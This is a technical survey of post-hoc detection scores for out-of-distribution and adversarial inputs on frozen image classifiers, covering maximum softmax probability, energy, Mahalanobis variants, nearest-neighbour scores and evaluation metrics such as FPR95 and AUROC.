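# Detection scores for adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs computed on frozen neural networks

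## What a detection score on a frozen network is, and how it is judged

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this even when the picture shows something outside the list or someone has altered it to fool the network. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and adversarial-example detection aim to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

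Many of the methods work on a frozen network, whose weights stay fixed after training. They compute a post-hoc score from the network's outputs or internal activations and compare it with a threshold. If the score falls on the accepted side of the threshold, the system uses the classifier's prediction. Otherwise it flags the input, for instance by passing it to a person. The score may be a distance to the training data, a measure of non-conformity with that data, a residual, or the confidence of a second model. The simplest scores are computed directly from the classifier's output.

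### From input to class probabilities

Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A photograph enters as an array of pixel values $x$. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new vector of activations, typically by a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer before the class scores is the penultimate layer, and its activations $h(x)$ are the features. A final linear layer, with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, turns the features into one raw score per class, the logits:

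$$z(x) = W^{\top}h(x) + b$$

The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the network returns that class as its prediction.

A detector can use a network's features, logits or probabilities, and *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes what information each choice loses. The final layer usually maps a long feature vector to a shorter list of logits, so part of the feature vector can change without changing any logit. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes no probability. A score that uses only features ignores the weights $W$ that tie features to particular classes.

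The reasons for leaving the network frozen are mostly practical. The network needs no retraining, and, as Wang and colleagues note, accuracy on the original task stays the same. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which an organization reuses one trained network across several tasks and has no OOD examples to train on. Fine-tuning would also require a separate variant of the model for each task, a drawback that *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises for large pretrained models. However, a post-hoc score depends only on what the network already computes, so it cannot use a difference that the network did not learn to represent.

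### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

Papers on detection often say they aim to catch the classifier's failures, but then measure something else. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical classifier that separates apes from bears. A photograph of a bear that the network labels "ape" is an ordinary misclassified input, because the correct class was available and the network chose the other one. A meerkat and a house number are both out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because neither belongs to either class. The meerkat is near-OOD because it is still an animal photograph, and the house number is far-OOD.

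Whether an input is misclassified depends on the network, while whether it is OOD depends only on the data. The two labels can therefore require opposite decisions from a detector. A user would want the misclassified bear flagged, but a standard OOD test counts this as a false alarm because bears belong to the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues propose removing such cases when a test concerns new classes.

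Other inputs are borderline because they belong to a class the network was taught but look different from its training images, such as a blurry dog or an ape of a breed missing from the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, treats these inputs as in-distribution (ID) with a shifted appearance and reserves "OOD" for classes the network was never taught. For a CIFAR-10 network, its near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of object photographs, and its far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a clear division, so the benchmark groups OOD datasets for ImageNet by how hard they are for existing detectors to identify. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection partly by definition.

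An adversarial example starts from an ordinary input $x$ with true class $y$. Somebody changes it on purpose into $x'$ so that the classifier no longer predicts $y$, while keeping the change within a size limit $\epsilon$:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

The subscript $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. With $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$. The limit should be small enough that a person would still give the picture its original label. An adversarial bear therefore still has a correct answer on the list, unlike the meerkat. It differs from an ordinary misclassified bear because somebody searched for the change that causes the error.

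An attacker can alter OOD inputs under the same kind of limit to make a network or detector accept them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) alters noise images to raise the network's confidence, with $p=\infty$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$ on pixel values between 0 and 1.

A good result on one of these targets is no evidence about the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested detection of errors and OOD inputs separately and left adversarial examples to another paper.

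### Maximum softmax probability

That baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) marks the input as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the MSP directly as confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. But when a real digit was paired at random with a noise input, the digit had the higher MSP about nine times out of ten, so the MSP can be useful for ranking inputs even when it is badly misleading as a probability.

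Why would a network be so confident about something unlike its training data? Hein and colleagues proved a general result for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $z(x) = Vx + a$. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays in one region for good, and the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

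$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Since the softmax depends only on gaps between logits, the probability of the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same row of $V$, a condition that practically any normally trained network meets.

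The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. It does show that nothing in the architecture makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, does not fix this. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that dominates far from the data, but this changes the network, so it is no longer frozen.

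### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level of the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. High energy marks an input as suspicious, and papers often report the negative energy $-E(x)$ so that higher means more normal. Consider a three-class network with logits (10, 2, 1) for one input and (5, −3, −4) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same for both inputs, so both have an MSP of 0.9995, but their negative energies are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues report a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a house number from the SVHN dataset had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

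The two scores are close relatives. Write $z_{\max}$ for the largest logit and $R$ for the sum of $e^{z_k - z_{\max}}$ over all the other classes, so that $R$ is large when the predicted class has strong rivals. With $T=1$:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = -\log(1+R), \qquad -E = z_{\max} + \log(1+R)$$

High logits for the other classes make an input more suspicious under MSP but, for a given largest logit, less suspicious under the energy score. A third score, the maximum logit, uses $z_{\max}$ alone. The best of the three seems to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared them on three image classifiers and found MSP best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on Swin Transformer. This weakens the 2020 paper's claim that energy is generally better.

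The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so a network could add any amount to all the logits of an input without changing the loss, and the energy would shift by that amount. This leaves a gap in the theoretical case for energy, in which Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training inputs and that high energy therefore indicates an unlikely input. Whether the level of the logits carries useful information has to be tested on each network. The scaling argument above also applies to energy, because wherever the largest logit grows with $\alpha$, the negative energy grows too and the far-away input looks more and more normal.

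### Setting a threshold and measuring the result

To turn a score into a decision, practitioners usually score ID inputs held out from training and set a threshold that 95% of them pass. According to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), they currently compute the threshold once after training and recompute it only if the ID task changes significantly. They don't need OOD data for this, because ID data are enough to set the false-alarm rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that weighing false alarms against missed OOD inputs would require OOD examples.

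At a fixed threshold, the share of misses can vary widely between OOD datasets. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, on a CIFAR-10 network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet images, 11% of images from the scene dataset LSUN and 51% of the house numbers. They object to the common practice of choosing a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, because a deployed system has to use a single threshold.

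Those percentages of missed OOD inputs are FPR95 values. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Some papers report its complement, the share of OOD inputs caught at that threshold, as the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, so an FPR95 of 51% is equivalent to a true negative rate of 49%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input (ties count half), so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC and FPR95 can rank two detection scores differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, replacing MSP with energy improved FPR95 from 48% to 36% but lowered AUROC from 0.919 to 0.910.

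Average precision looks at the pile of flagged inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Going down the list from the most to the least suspicious input gives a precision $P_n$ and a recall $R_n$ at each step, and

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Papers often report average precision as the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR. A random detector's score is roughly the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so scores from test sets with different shares are not comparable. Many authors recommend average precision over AUROC when OOD inputs are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects this as a general rule for comparing models and shows that average precision can unduly favor improvements in subgroups where positives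 are more common.

The meaning of "true positive" depends on which class is positive, and papers differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 defined above. *What Information Matters?* (2026) treats OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD inputs as positive in their benchmark. The same detector can have quite different FPR95 values under the two conventions. Average precision also changes, but AUROC stays the same as long as the scores change sign along with the labels.

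### When OOD inputs are rare

None of the rates above gives the probability that a flagged input is OOD, because that also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and catches 90% of OOD inputs, so its FPR95 is 10%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OOD | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
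| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. If half of the inputs were OOD, as in a balanced test set, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half of its alarms to be right when 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector would have to accept about 99.1% of ID inputs and still catch 90 of the 100 OOD ones. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022) finds in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the problem persists with newer machine-learning detectors.

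On continuous video, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used frozen image networks to flag unusual frames in surveillance footage, with a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames. Even when training and test footage came from the same dataset, the median was about 26,400 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. An hour has only 36,000 frames at that speed, so most of these false alarms reflect a weak score, which had an average AUROC of 0.70. But a detector that wrongly flagged just 5% of normal frames would still raise up to 1,800 false alarms an hour.

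## Distance to class centres: the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score flags an input whose features lie far from the average features of every training class. It measures distance relative to the spread of the training features, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where those features vary little. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed it as a single detector for both OOD inputs and adversarial examples.

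### The Gaussian model behind the distance

The score starts from a model of how features are distributed within each class. Suppose that the features $h$ of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The classes then form clusters of the same shape in different places. Up to a constant factor that is the same for every class,

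$$p(h \mid c) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\right)$$

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. Multiply each density by $\beta_c$, the share of inputs that belong to class $c$, and divide by the sum over all classes. Expanding the exponent gives a term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ that does not depend on the class, so it cancels from the fraction. The result is

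$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c^{\top}h + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^{\top}h + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c$$

This is exactly a softmax classifier, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax. The converse does not hold. Any densities of the form $g(h)\,e^{w_c^{\top}h + a_c}$ also lead to a softmax, because the common factor $g(h)$ cancels in the same way. The usual training loss rewards correct class probabilities and does not directly constrain $g$, but $g$ matters a great deal to a detector because it helps determine how common a feature vector is.

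Lee and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and write only that the features "might" follow such Gaussians. To support this, they used features from a 34-layer ResNet to assign each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. This is good evidence that the class means are sensibly placed, but much weaker evidence about the shape of the clusters far from their centres, where a detector has to set its threshold.

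Fitting the model takes one pass over the $N$ training images, $N_c$ of which belong to class $c$:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, so a low value marks the input as suspicious:

$$M(x) = -\min_c\,\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

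Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means $(0,0)$ and $(0,6)$ and shared covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$. The standard deviation within each class is 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second.

| Feature vector | Ordinary distance to (0,0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (0,0) | Squared Mahalanobis distance to (0,6) | Logit lead of the first class |
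|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 146.25 | 72 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 81 | 36 |
| (20, 0) | 20 | 100 | 244 | 72 |

The point $(3,0)$ is 1.5 standard deviations from the first mean, which gives a squared distance of $3^2/4 = 2.25$. The point $(0,1.5)$ is closer in ordinary distance but three standard deviations away, so its squared distance is larger, $1.5^2/0.25 = 9$, and it is the more suspicious of the two.

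Moving from $(3,0)$ to $(20,0)$, in the last row, raises the squared Mahalanobis distance from 2.25 to 100 but leaves the maximum softmax probability at practically 1. The two class means differ only in the second feature, so the gap between the logits stays at 72.

### The full 2018 detector

Lee and colleagues refined the score by slightly changing the input and by also using scores from earlier layers. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they average each channel's activations over the image area, which leaves one number per channel, and then estimate the class means and a covariance for that layer. Scoring a new input then takes four steps.

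1. Find the class $\hat c$ whose mean at layer $\ell$ is nearest.
2. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance to that mean: $\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M_\ell(x)\big)$.
3. Run $\hat x$ through the network and compute the score $M_\ell(\hat x)$ at that layer.
4. Repeat for the other layers and add up the results as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

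The shift in step 2 improves the score of every input, so it helps detection only if ID inputs gain more than OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues support this with experiments but give no derivation. The step also slows the detector because it needs a gradient calculation for each layer and each input.

Earlier layers are worth including because they sometimes separate the data better than the last one. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, they often did so for LSUN scenes and Tiny ImageNet images. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from a logistic regression trained on labeled examples to tell ID from bad inputs by their layer scores. A layer with a useless score gets a weight near zero. The network stays frozen, but the detector now needs examples of bad inputs. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images.

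They measured the effect of each refinement on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. The true negative rates below are for a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | True negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, neither refinement | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with input pre-processing | 92.3% | 0.983 |
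| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The distance alone outperformed the maximum softmax probability but fell well short of ODIN, which also perturbs the input. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN on OOD images too. With either refinement added, the distance outperformed ODIN.

### Dependence on the tuning data

A deployed detector will receive OOD inputs that were unavailable during tuning. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments, tuning on adversarial examples instead of OOD images. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The true negative rates for the ResNet changed as follows.

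| Training data | OOD data | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 94.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the Mahalanobis detector keeps its performance when it is tuned without OOD images. This fairly describes some of their results, but not the three for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the detector missed more than half of the SVHN images, though it still did better than the other methods. ODIN's detection rate fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% of the maximum softmax probability.

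A detector tuned on real OOD images can still fail on OOD images from a different dataset. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tuned the same kind of detector on SVHN and tested it on other OOD data. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.584 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.434 on LSUN, which is worse than guessing. It was 0.982 on both when the tuning images came from the matching dataset. Tuning on LSUN and testing on SVHN worked much better than the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.925. A user who did not know the future OOD inputs could not tell which of these cases applied.

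Since 2018, researchers have moved to using only the penultimate layer, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*, which removes the need for a regression to weight the layers. The plain score looks far weaker on current benchmarks than in the 2018 results. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and found an average FPR95 of 90.7% over six OOD datasets, worse than the 79.9% for the maximum softmax probability.

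### Adversarial examples in the 2018 tests

Lee and colleagues used four attacks to make adversarial examples: FGSM; the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps; DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the prediction changes; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change by numerical optimization. In the "known attack" setting, they trained the logistic regression on examples of the same attack it later had to detect. In the "unknown attack" setting, they trained it only on FGSM examples.

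For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for known attacks ranged from 0.916 (DeepFool) to 0.999 (FGSM). When the regression was trained only on FGSM, the AUROC hardly changed for the basic iterative method (0.996 to 0.989) or Carlini-Wagner (0.958 to 0.939), but fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for DeepFool. Local intrinsic dimensionality, an earlier score based on distances to neighboring training examples, reached 0.822 on known Carlini-Wagner attacks. The paper's introduction presents the 95.8% for Carlini-Wagner as a true negative rate, but its results table lists it as AUROC, so it is not the share of attacks caught.

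None of these attacks targeted the detector. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, minimizes

$$\lambda\, d(x, x') - \mathcal{L}\big(y, P(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

where $d$ is the size of the change, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss on the true label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The Mahalanobis score appears nowhere in this formula, so the attack has no reason to keep the features close to a class mean. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a term for it. The necessary gradient is easy to get, since the detector computes it in its own pre-processing step. Later work such as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) turned to attacks on the detection scores themselves.

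### Which feature directions do the work

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the score works at all, since they found its central assumption, that all classes share one covariance matrix, implausible. The final layer compares features with class weights by inner products, so the direction of a feature vector largely determines its class. The features of each class tend to form an elongated cluster pointing away from the origin, and clusters that point in different directions cannot have the same covariance matrix.

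To see which parts of the feature space matter, they split the distance into separate directions. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the training features along each of them. For a given class mean $\mu$, the squared distance is a sum over directions:

$$(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^{\top}(h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

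Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes directions with little variance count as much as those with a lot. In the two-feature example, the directions are the two axes and the variances are 4 and 0.25.

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN as the OOD data. The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. The score had an AUROC of 0.881 using only these nine directions, 0.941 using only the other 503, and 0.939 using all 512. However, a classifier using only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

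The detector was therefore mostly picking up unusual activity in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels and measured the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. This marginal score also had an AUROC of 0.939. The classes therefore contributed almost nothing on this test, even though distance to the nearest class mean sounds like a measure of confidence in the predicted class.

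House numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, and the result does not carry over to harder cases. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) repeated the analysis with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets, while ID and OOD inputs looked similar along the rest. The marginal score, which worked well on house numbers, had an AUROC of only 0.529.

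The best directions to use depend on the network as well as the OOD data. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score on large pretrained image models using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some models needed just a few high-variance directions for good detection, while others needed most of them. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, did best with mainly low-variance directions. A fixed selection of directions is therefore unlikely to work for every network and OOD dataset.

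Low-variance directions also cause a numerical problem, because dividing by a variance close to zero magnifies small estimation errors. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which also ensures that the matrix has an inverse.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues wanted to remove the directions in which ID and OOD inputs look alike without having to choose a cutoff. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

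$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(x) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

The score is again the negative of the smallest value over the classes. Apart from constants, it compares how probable the features are under the best-fitting class Gaussian with how probable they are under a Gaussian fitted to all the training data. In a direction that does not distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel.

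A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how much the uninformative directions can matter. They generated two classes with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the first feature, the classes had means of −1 and 1, and the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other features had the same distribution for all inputs. An OOD input is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every input, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation hides much of the difference, so the plain score had an AUROC of only 0.83. Subtracting the second distance removed the variation, and the relative score separated in-distribution and OOD inputs perfectly.

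Real networks gave smaller and less consistent gains. Ren and colleagues report these AUROC values for near-OOD detection:

| Network | Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
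| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

On the networks trained from scratch, the relative score mainly raised the distance's detection performance to that of the maximum softmax probability. On the fine-tuned transformer, the plain distance performed better than the relative score. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features, so the subtraction would have little to correct.

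The plain Mahalanobis score can get worse as the classifier gets better. On a network that classifies bacteria from short DNA sequences, the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531 between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative score's AUROC rose along with the accuracy and then leveled off.

The subtraction discards useful information, because the formula cancels deviations in any direction that does not distinguish the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected the house numbers through deviations in those directions. Across the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested, the average FPR95 was 41.8% for the relative score and 42.5% for the plain one, so the relative score is hardly a general improvement.

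### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein traced many failures of the plain score to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly equal. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. An input with a short feature vector got a small Mahalanobis distance whether it was ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD inputs.

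This explains some odd errors. A plain black or single-color image produces little activity in the network and therefore short features. The SwinV2 detector failed ten of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each at the usual threshold.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input:

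$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}$$

With this scaling, the SwinV2 detector passed all 17 tests. The FPR95 of SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset checked for stray ImageNet classes. The average FPR95 over the 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Scaling also lowered the average FPR95 of the relative score, from 41.8% to 38.9%, but this was still higher than the simpler method's 34.9%.

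Mahalanobis++ did worse than the plain score on three of the 44 models. Two were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, which supports the explanation. For the larger of the two, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. On the third model, a ResNet-50, it rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

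Janiak and colleagues make the amount of scaling adjustable by dividing the feature vector $h(x)$ by $\lVert h(x)\rVert^{\beta}$, so that $\beta=0$ gives the plain score and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. They choose $\beta$ for each model from the geometry of its ID features, without using OOD images. Over 12 ImageNet transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain score, 36.0% for Mahalanobis++ and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. FPR95 varied much more between models, from 25.3% to 45.7% with the plain score.

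Other repairs keep the distance and add to it or adjust the covariance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance dynamically, and reports better near-OOD detection with both the plain and the relative score. Kim and Yoon start from Mahalanobis++ and look at the distances to all the classes. An ID input tends to be close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot, while an OOD input is often at a similar distance from all of them. Their score rewards this variation:

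$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big]$$

Here $d_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ after scaling. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, FPR95 was 62.9% for the plain score, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for the new score. The new score's FPR95 was still 75.9% on SSB-Hard, the harder of the two near-OOD datasets. The variance term also reintroduces a weight to tune, $\alpha$, which Kim and Yoon chose using a validation set that contains OOD images.

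### Several layers without a regression

Earlier layers have returned in a simpler form. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, average the activations over the image area at the last three stages of a convolutional network, as Lee and colleagues did at each layer. They scale the resulting vectors $\hat h_\ell(x)$ to unit length and compute a unit-length average $p_{\ell,c}$ for each class, called a prototype. The score is the similarity to the best-matching prototype at each stage, averaged over the $L$ stages:

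$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\max_c\ \hat h_\ell(x)^{\top}p_{\ell,c}$$

A low $s(x)$ marks the input as suspicious. All stages have equal weight, so the method needs no logistic regression or OOD images to train one. Gul and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the earliest, middle or last stage, but equal weights worked best. The method uses no covariance matrix. For vectors of unit length, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2 - 2a^{\top}b$, so a higher similarity means a smaller Euclidean distance, which counts a deviation equally in every direction.

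On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method's average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 43.0%, compared with 50.9% for a Mahalanobis detector. On another network, RegNet, its average was 37.4%, worse than the 31.1% of ReAct, a method that caps unusually large activations. But ReAct did much worse on the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 95.9%.

Near-OOD inputs remained difficult to detect. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Prototype Fusion wrongly accepted 22.3% of house-number images but 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The maximum softmax probability wrongly accepted slightly fewer CIFAR-10 images, 77.3%.

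## Distance to individual training examples

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a class well only if its features form a single, roughly Gaussian cluster. A detector can avoid this assumption by storing the training features and comparing each new input with individual examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality and rejected a Gaussian shape at the 5% level. With thousands of examples per class, such a test also detects harmless deviations from a Gaussian, so the detector's performance is better evidence.

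### The k-th-nearest-neighbor score

Sun and colleagues measure the distance from an input to its $k$-th closest training example:

1. Run every training image through the network once, divide its features by their length, and store the result.
2. Compute the features $h(x)$ of the new input and scale them in the same way, which gives $\hat h(x)$.
3. Sort the stored vectors by their distance to $\hat h(x)$ and take the $k$-th, $\hat h_{(k)}$.

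$$r_k(x) = \lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A large $r_k$ marks the input as suspicious. The score does not use class labels, unlike Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a conformal method that compares the labels of neighbors.

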